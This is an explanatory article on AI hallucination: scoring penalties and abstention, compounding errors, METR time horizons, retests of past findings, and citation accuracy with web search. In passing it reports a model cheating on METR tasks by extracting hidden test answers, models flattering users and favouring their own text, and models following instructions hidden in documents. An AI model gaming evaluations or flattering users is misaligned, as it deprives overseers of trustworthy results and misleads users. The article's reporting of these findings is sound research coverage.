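These objections apply to any single threshold for all uses, and Kalai and colleagues accept much of the argument. Their answer is to print the threshold in the question. But they concede that ordinary users rarely state one, so a test with printed penalties resembles everyday use less than a test without them.

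### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The penalty helps only if a model adjusts its behaviour in response. The four large models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering. A penalty supplies an incentive, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

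The stated threshold seems to have almost no effect on smaller models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it by less than one percentage point. Abstention had little room to rise, but it also barely changed in four other models that abstained on only 38–66% of questions.

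Moon then gave the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so they didn't need to estimate it themselves. The 12 versions still barely took the threshold into account. This suggests that the problem isn't only that they estimate their own accuracy poorly, though some also factored in their own estimate of whether the answer was correct.

Training one of these models to follow thresholds only partly worked. After Moon trained it on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5. It should have answered at least as many at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training, but it answered only 17%. Asking it to "keep your reply to a few words" nearly eliminated the effect of the training, raising the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%.

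Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, as IBM did with Watson's buzzer. In Moon's version, the model judges whether its own answer is correct, a program converts that judgement into a probability using questions with known answers, and the user sees the answer only if the probability is above $t$. Raising the threshold therefore never lets through more answers. At 0.5 this version clearly beat the "I abstain" line, mostly by answering more questions. But the conversion may not carry over to new subjects. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 0.75, the system scored worse than if it had never answered.

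### Who had adopted penalties by late 2026

Some testers now penalise wrong answers. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which describes the benchmark, cites Kalai and colleagues' criticism as a reason for its scoring. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues say that Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" with the same penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) grades products that answer questions from a collection of documents and subtracts 4 points for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold.

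Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for bluffing, but a model presumably gets no credit for admitting ignorance either.

These add to the older tests, whereas Kalai and colleagues asked for wholesale reform. They give the example of Google, whose 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 reported SimpleQA results as plain accuracy, although the test's creators didn't intend it to be used that way.

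Some models have become much better at abstaining. Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions and partial answers. In November 2025, The Decoder, a news site, reported rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. By April 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. On 1 November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, put the lowest at 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in October, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the change is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

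The name of this measure misleads people. The blog Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right, so about 37% of its responses were wrong, or roughly two for every three correct ones. The blog mistakenly concludes that the model produced about 1.5 false answers for each correct one.

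A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. A model that knows very little can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

The reversal in the imaginary test also occurred in the November 2026 results. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Fable leads Carbon by 9 points on accuracy but trails by 8 when each wrong answer loses one point. If each wrong answer lost three points, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. Someone who checks every answer might still prefer Fable, because it gives more correct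 ones.

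## How small errors accumulate in long answers and long tasks

Each question in a quiz like SimpleQA tests one fact, but a chatbot that writes a ten-page report or repairs software has to get hundreds of things right. Even a low error rate on each could leave a high chance of at least one mistake.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, has turned this into an argument against language models in general. In slides for a seminar at New York University, described by the trade news site PPC Land, he called models that write token by token "doomed". Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If each token fails independently of the others, the probability that all $n$ tokens are good is

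$$(1-e)^n$$

With a per-token error rate $e$ of 1%, the chance that a 100-token answer is flawless is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses this decline as a half-life of roughly $0.69/e$ tokens, the length at which the chance of a flawless answer falls to half. That is about 70 tokens when $e$ is 1% and about 700 when it is 0.1%.

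If $e$ falls tenfold, an answer can therefore be ten times as long and equally reliable. LeCun is right that with any fixed $e$ above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. But users want answers of some particular length, and for a given length the formula only sets how small $e$ has to be. For a 1,000-token answer to have a 99% chance of being flawless, $e$ has to be about 0.001%.

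### What the formula assumes

Miranda points out that the algebra is sound but rests on three assumptions: $e$ is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Errors tend to cluster on hard questions. A model that makes no errors on nine questions in ten but gets 10% of the tokens wrong on the tenth would have an average error rate of 1% per token. About 90% of its 100-token answers would be flawless, compared with 37% if every token independently had a 1% chance of being wrong.

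Many errors are also harmless. An answer that says "sofa" where most people would write "couch" is still correct, so counting unexpected words as errors overestimates $e$. And a biography with a wrong middle initial counts as a failure under the formula, which requires every token to be right, but most readers could still use it.

The assumption that matters most in LeCun's formula is that an answer that goes off track never recovers. Miranda's post suggests comparing the formula with a model in which answers can recover, but reports no results from doing so. Suppose an answer that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and one that is off track has a 20% chance of being put right. As the answer gets longer, the chance that it is on track levels off at $0.20/(0.20+0.01)$, or about 95%, rather than falling towards zero.

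A model can repair a mistake only if something reveals it. In programming, that may be an error message or a failed test, and in mathematics, a program that checks proofs. Reasoning models can also reread their own notes. OpenAI's o1 wrote far more text than GPT-4 when it decoded ciphers and got far more of them right, although the formula predicts fewer correct answers as the text gets longer if $e$ stays the same. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, saw a similar change in about 60 failed attempts at longer tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, while a newer model was much better at adapting.

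### Snowballing

One error can also lead to another, because a language model builds on its own earlier mistakes. If a model is asked whether 97 is prime and begins with "No", it may add that 97 is 7 times 13, because a pair of factors usually follows such an opening. The same model may correctly answer 91 when asked separately what 7 times 13 is.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave the name *snowballing* to errors that lead a model to make further false claims. They wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 identified 87%, so most of them didn't come from missing knowledge. The models had answered before working through the question, then produced explanations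 to fit their answers. Reasoning models avoid some of these errors by working through the question first. Snowballing can also continue from one reply to the next. In a test called HalluHard, models repeated wrong references in later turns of a conversation.

### Do larger models snowball more?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) claims that "bigger language models are less reliable" because their errors snowball faster. Most of the evidence comes from Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, in six sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The models wrote long factual answers from memory, and a version of Claude with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to the end.

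The results below are for questions on a wide range of topics. The last column multiplies out the other two and is only approximate.

| Weights (billions) | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 | 11% | 153% | 28% |

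The largest model was far more truthful at the start of an answer but got worse much faster in relative terms. The paper's title overstates the finding, though, because even at the end of an answer, the largest model made unsupported claims less than half as often as the smallest did at the beginning. Over whole answers, the checker found support for 75% of the largest model's claims and 37% of the smallest's.

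The relative rise is large partly because the starting rate is small. The decay was about 9 percentage points for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion model and 17 for the largest, so it did not increase steadily with model size. On another set of questions, about subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, the relative rise was also uneven, at 75% for the 8-billion model, 31% for the 14-billion one and 90% for the largest.

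Chakrabarti also measured how much one unsupported claim raises the chance that the next is unsupported too. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest in this part of the study, it was 1.71 times as likely. Here too the ratio rose while the errors became rarer. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to about 50%.

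These ratios don't prove that one fabrication causes the next. An answer may begin with a person's best-known achievements and then move to a poorly documented childhood, where errors would cluster even if none influenced another. Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim, so the pattern can't be explained simply by some topics being harder than others. It could still arise because some parts of an answer are harder than others.

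An experiment gives better evidence of a causal link. As a weaker model wrote an answer, a stronger model also calculated probabilities for each next word. When the two disagreed sharply, Chakrabarti adjusted the weaker model's probabilities to reduce the spread of their disagreement. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models from three families. The adjustment kept the average disagreement fixed so that the weaker model wouldn't simply copy the stronger one's predictions. Still, the stronger model's probabilities determined which words became less likely, so some of its knowledge may have influenced the answer. The method also requires running a stronger model, which could be used to write the answer instead.

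If snowballing works as Chakrabarti describes, it makes it harder for a model to abstain. The model's uncertainty jumped at the first fabrication but dropped by half within one token. A common detector, which samples several versions of a claim and checks whether they agree in meaning, gave scores about 30% lower for later fabrications than for the first. A check that relies on a model's uncertainty would therefore miss many of the later errors.

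The study tested only a few models from outside the Qwen3 family, all open and much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. They ran with reasoning switched off, and the tests did not cover computer code or answers based on supplied documents. No human checked Claude's verdicts. The findings may not apply to a commercial reasoning model with web search, which can look up a doubtful claim before building on it.

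### Time horizons

Long tasks test accumulated error more directly. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, which it defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

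A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it; the agent usually takes several times less. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which are largely in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the length of the rest. Each agent attempts every task several times. METR fits the agent's success rates with a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

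Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, given that it hasn't failed already. If $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. The 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Halving the failure rate per minute doubles the length of task an agent can complete at any given success rate.

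The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord found the first prediction close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fits later AI models less well. The METR figures for o3 and GPT-5 are taken from a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 from a March note by METR (2026). All but the last row use METR's original set of tasks.

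| Agent | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (newer tasks) | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 70 min |

At 50% reliability, Opus 4.5 could do tasks more than twice as long as GPT-5 could, but at 80% reliability, it could handle tasks only two minutes longer. Someone who needs dependable work would have seen much less progress than someone who can accept failure half the time.

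### Why unequal tasks widen the gap

Ord already mentions a likely reason in a footnote to his first paper: tasks of the same length may not be equally hard for an agent. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks of each length have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task. At 20 minutes, the agent completes about 98% of the easy tasks and 63% of the hard ones, an average of 80%. At 97 minutes, it completes 89% and 11%, an average of 50%. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, rather than the third it would be if all tasks had the same half-life. This is because failures on the hard tasks quickly lower the average to 80%, but success on the easy tasks delays its fall to 50%.

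In METR's data, GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts would all have succeeded on fewer than 2% of the tasks. A user who reruns a failed task will therefore often see it fail again.

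Ord has since dropped the constant-hazard model and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted a new analysis in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then $e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $e$ is the mathematical constant (not the error rate), $s$ sets the time scale, and a $k$ below 1 means that the hazard falls. Estimates of $k$ for agents cluster around 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% one. For Opus 4.5 that gives 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 but still too long, and Ord says he is puzzled by the difference.

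However, a falling curve like this doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant or even rising failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls, two successes at the shorter task are less likely than one success at the longer task, and if it rises, they are more likely.

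Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For the leading models, two successes were typically about as likely as one success at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising rate. But the calculation assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the result for the newer tasks disappears when Zhao uses only those that METR timed people doing. A rising rate could mean that mistakes compound, or equally that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent.

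Agents may fail more often on long tasks because those tasks are harder overall, not because they contain more chances to make a mistake. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's model, treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. This model fits the data about as well as Ord's, so time horizons alone are weak evidence for LeCun's argument that errors accumulate.

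### How far to trust the newest figures

Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from how METR measures them. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and pushes the two horizons apart. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to over 2 hours. Errors in estimated task lengths have a similar effect. A rough correction for them gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 h 38 min and an 80% horizon of 1 h 16 min, a ratio of 0.17. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than either, and its margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction.

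The tasks are also no longer hard enough to measure the best agents well. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but by May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden test answers. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

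METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles every 3.6 months.

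OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work are much lower. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of 4-to-8-hour tasks, up from 13%. An agent with a 50% horizon of a week should manage well over half of the tasks in both groups. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, because they come with full instructions and a program can score the result.

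The same figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate. When the length of a task doubled, the agents' success rate fell from 46% to 35%, whereas a constant failure rate would have squared it, to 21%. The kind of work made a bigger difference than the length. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored the training of a model and in 25% when they wrote code for running one. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise since March may not be due to better models alone.

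## Which errors have faded in newer and larger models

People give AI systems different work as the systems improve, so it is hard to tell from records of everyday use which errors have faded. Giving old and new models the same prompts is a fairer test. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used this approach to check whether 50 widely cited findings about how language models behave, many of them about faults, still held for 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. Nearly half of the effects had mostly disappeared.

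Comparing larger and smaller models of the same generation shows the effect of scale more clearly than comparing models by release date, because newer models differ from older ones in more than size. Some errors have declined from one generation to the next even though they barely change with size.

### Fifty findings retested

The 50 findings come from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. For each one, Queen and Zou repeated the original set-up with newer models and measured how much of the published effect remained, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the paper and 0 means it has gone. They fitted a trend line to these values by release date and took its value on 30 September 2026. If a fifth of the effect or less remained, they classed the finding as expired.

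| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in unusual number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing references |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | failing at questions that need two facts joined together, inventing software package names, stating falsehoods about specialist subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly matters of preference and judgement |
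| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | favouring the model's own text, praising what the user likes, producing uneven "random" numbers |

The errors that have weakened include the "reversal curse", in which a model can name an actor's mother but can't name the actor when given the mother's name. They also include errors that attackers exploit, such as following instructions hidden in a document.

The effects that faded lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of *Nature*'s report on the retest. Models stopped overcomplicating simple math problems within about a month and a half, but they kept describing Black women as resilient disproportionately often for more than three years.

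The most striking improvement is in invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two models rarely invented references, though some other models still invented them.

A finding can count as "expired" while the error persists. The threshold is a fifth of the original effect, so a finding that 55% of references were invented could expire with 11%, or about one in nine, still false. The label also describes a trend line, and an individual model can still show a strong effect. The best models invent far fewer references than the threshold allows. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the retest, interprets the retest's results as showing that the leading models'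 rates are at or close to zero.

Queen and Zou chose the 50 findings because many researchers had cited them, not at random, and developers are more likely to fix well-known faults. Developers may also have trained newer models on the published prompts, as some seem to have done with the "strawberry" question. The 44% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often well-known faults fade, but it may be too high for faults that nobody has studied.

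Queen and Zou published the analysis as a web page without peer review, so no independent reviewer has examined how they measured the 50 effects or fitted the trends. Turner argues that months of review would have made the results stale. As an example, he cites a paper that *PLOS One* published in April 2026, which reports that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. Its AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A reader who wants to know whether an error still exists should therefore check which model the researchers tested before looking at the paper's date.

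Invented references have meanwhile become more common in published science. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 57 per 10,000 in the first weeks of 2026. This is consistent with the retest because a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, so those published in early 2026 were mostly written with models from 2025 or earlier. Far more authors were also using chatbots by then than in 2023.

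### Flattery, self-preference and random numbers

In the retest, Queen and Zou found that one form of flattery had grown and another had almost disappeared. Newer models are more inclined to praise whatever the user already likes, so a poem may get a warmer review if the user says they love it. But they rarely abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it, which older models often did. Some press coverage exaggerated the rise, such as Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, which tells Russian readers that models flatter more and more.

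The difference probably exists because developers can check one of these behaviours more easily than the other. If a model correctly says that 7 times 13 is 91 and then gives in to a user who insists on 93, a program can detect the mistake and training can penalise it. No program can establish how good a poem is, so developers have to rely on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a few days after releasing it, because users complained that it praised all their ideas, even harmful ones. Губайловский reports that the company blamed its reliance on users' immediate reactions during training.

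Models have also become more likely to prefer their own writing to text by people or other models. An earlier finding that models favour AI-written abstracts no longer holds, and the trend now points slightly the other way, so this is not a general preference for machine-written text. Self-preference matters when a language model grades the output of others, as in many current benchmarks. If a developer also uses a model's ratings to choose replies for training its successor, the successor may learn the older model's style along with whatever made the replies good.

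Models probably got worse at picking random numbers because of training that otherwise makes them more useful. If a user asks a thousand times for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up about a hundred times. This requires the model to give all ten numbers the same probability, but post-training usually rewards it for concentrating probability on a few good answers. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was less calibrated after reinforcement learning is consistent with this explanation. A chatbot that can run code can avoid the problem by drawing the number with a one-line program.

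A quirk can also pass from one version to the next. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 had a habit of mentioning goblins. Developers often reuse training examples and rewards for a new version, and sometimes train it on an older model's replies. Mentioning a goblin doesn't make an answer wrong, so developers have no reason to remove the habit based on accuracy tests. This habit does little harm, but a less visible one, such as a slight bias in how a model rates job applicants, could spread in the same way.

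### What size does within one generation

The best evidence on model size in commercial chatbots comes from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026), a deliberately difficult test with 950 opening questions in law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model read the chatbot's answers and wrote two follow-up questions, so every conversation had three turns. The chatbots had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

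An automatic judge then searched the web for each cited source, read the full text where it could, and decided whether the source existed and supported the claim. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if either check fails. This is stricter than the usual definition, because even a true statement counts as one if its citation gives the wrong year. In programming, they count the whole answer as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, function or option.

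These are the rates without web search, as percentages of claims or, for programming, of answers:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64 | 93 | 93 | 55 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 79 | 73 | 37 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 93 | 96 | 63 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |

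Nano, mini and the full GPT-5 are three sizes of one generation, all from August 2025. The full model's rate was about 30% lower than nano's in law and programming, but only 6 points lower in research and 3 points lower in medicine. Haiku and Opus, the smallest and largest Claude models of their generation, show a similar pattern. Opus had less than half Haiku's rate in programming but was still wrong on more than four-fifths of the claims about research and medicine.

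GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, and its error rate was 12 points lower in research and 20 points lower in medicine, the areas where size had helped least. More recent training data probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the questions concerned papers and guidelines from 2023 or earlier, before either model's training cut-off. Changes in post-training may explain it, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so GPT-5.2 may also be larger.

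The high rates in research and medicine partly reflect the choice of questions. Half of the research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, so the details needed to answer them probably appeared in very few places. This is similar to the problem with birthdays that appear only once in the training text, where a larger model still can't supply the missing fact. Size helps more with subjects that are uncommon but still well documented. Haiku invented something in 52% of its answers about Python and 67% of those about Elixir, a much less popular programming language. Opus did so in 20% and 23%, a gap of 3 percentage points compared with Haiku's 15.

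The judge made mistakes, so small differences are weak evidence. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers, and the judge agreed with them on 97% of decisions about whether a source was correct and 88% about whether it supported the claim. The judge was a version of GPT-5-mini, so it could have favored OpenAI's models. There is no obvious sign that it did, since a Claude model with web search had the lowest rate of all.

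### Impossible requests and plausible names

Larger models are much less likely to make something up when a request can't be met. In a September 2026 study of AI-written code, smaller models did this at a rate of 0.84 and larger models at a rate of 0.32. However, the larger models were hardly better with plausible but unpublished names of *packages*, the ready-made pieces of software that programmers download by name.

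A model with a better grasp of programming can often tell from a request itself that it is impossible, as when a user wants a function to sort a list without reading any of it. But it can't tell from a name such as "fast-csv-tools" whether the package exists, because the name follows the same pattern as thousands of real ones. The only way to find out is to look it up. Queen and Zou classed invented package names as an error that has weakened across model generations, so the problem can shrink, but programming skill alone doesn't remove it.

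A language model can also recognise a subject without knowing much about it. KGHaluBench, another test of language models, checks first whether a model recognises a subject and then whether it gets the details right. For example, a model may correctly describe a painter as a modern Indian artist but make up the size of one of her canvases.

Fan and colleagues found that models are most likely to guess when they have this partial knowledge. They wrote 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented subjects, such as how tall "Mount Everbriar" is. The models declined to answer more often when the subject was invented, and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. A model can apparently sometimes detect that an invented mountain is missing from its training text. An obscure painting appears there enough to seem familiar, and under right-or-wrong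 scoring a guess about it has some chance of earning a point.

This result seems to conflict with the one on package names, since an unpublished package leaves no trace either. The results may differ because package names combine common words in common ways, while "Everbriar" is an unusual name for a mountain. Neither study tested this explanation.

When a model is good at recognising subjects, its errors of detail can be harder to notice. A reader who asks about an obscure artist and gets a description of the wrong person will probably stop trusting the answer. If the nationality, period and style are all correct, the reader has less reason to check the measurements.

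### Web search and the source that says something else

Web search nearly solves the problem of missing facts for simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. About 3% of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong, so little room for improvement remains.

On the harder questions in HalluHard, search lowered the average hallucination rate from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, so hallucinations remained common. The effect varied by field. Search cut Opus's rate in medicine from 86% to 29%, but GPT-5.2's rate in law rose from 34% to 36%, and Opus's rate in programming rose from 26% to 29%.

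Much of the remaining error comes from citing real sources that don't support the claim. In one example from the study, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but said the test covers knowledge that changes over time, when the paper stresses that the answers should not change.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the cited source was nonexistent or wrongly described, and how often the claim lacked support. A claim can fail both checks, so the two rates overlap. Subtracting the first rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cited a correctly described source for something it didn't support:

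| Model | Source nonexistent or misdescribed | Source correct, claim unsupported | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% | 75% |
| The same, with search | 6% | 46% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 84% |
| The same, with search | 7% | 23% | 30% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references for both models. It barely changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that had a correct reference to a source that didn't support them. For Opus, search halved that share, but this may be due more to the pages Opus cited than to more careful reading. Opus relied more on encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so GPT-5.2 may have described papers after seeing little more than a title or summary.

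Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why models get titles right more often than content. Other papers and web pages repeat a title many times, but a detail from the methods section may appear only in the full text. The fix would be to let the model open and read the document, which depends on tools and computing cost rather than model size. Until developers do that, search makes a false claim look better supported, because the link beside it leads to a real paper.

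Three differences may explain why the table shows 28% and 39% bad references when Queen and Zou found that invented references have almost vanished. The models in HalluHard are about a year older than the newest ones in the retest. HalluHard also counts a real paper with a wrong citation detail as a failure, whereas Walters and Wilder looked for works that didn't exist. And a question about a paper with ten citations is more likely to produce a bad reference than a request for a general literature review.

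### Errors carried through a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the HalluHard conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and they counted how many of the wrong references from the first turn came back later. For the research questions, the share ranged from about 4% to 20%:

| Model | Wrong references in first turn | Repeated later |
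|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave far fewer wrong references than GPT-5 in the first turn but repeated twice as many of them. A newer model can therefore make fewer errors but repeat them more consistently, which could mislead a user who checks an answer by asking again in the same conversation. Still, at least 80% of the wrong references never came back, so repetition alone can't account for most of the errors in later turns. The follow-up questions may have asked for more specialised details.

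In programming conversations, by contrast, models made up fewer things in later turns. These conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to a particular function or a slow query, which left less room for invention. Whether a long conversation makes errors more likely therefore depends on how the requests change.

Models also do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit. Philippe Laban and his colleagues tested this on six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarising, by giving models the same information either in one message or over several. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, spreading the information out reduced performance by 39% in older models and 33% in models from GPT-5 onward. Some newer models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Laban suspects real losses are larger,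 because his simulated users never changed their minds. Lowering the temperature didn't help, but users can ask the model to summarise all their requests and paste the summary into a new conversation.

Invented references have nearly disappeared, and the improvement here is small by comparison, perhaps because most training examples and benchmarks give the whole task at once. A developer who tests only complete requests will not see the loss.

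### When a newer model is worse

Newer models have sometimes hallucinated more than older ones. PersonQA is OpenAI's test of factual questions about people. The company's first full reasoning model, o1, hallucinated on 16% of the questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released o1's successor, o3, which hallucinated on 33%, and the smaller o4-mini, which hallucinated on 48%.

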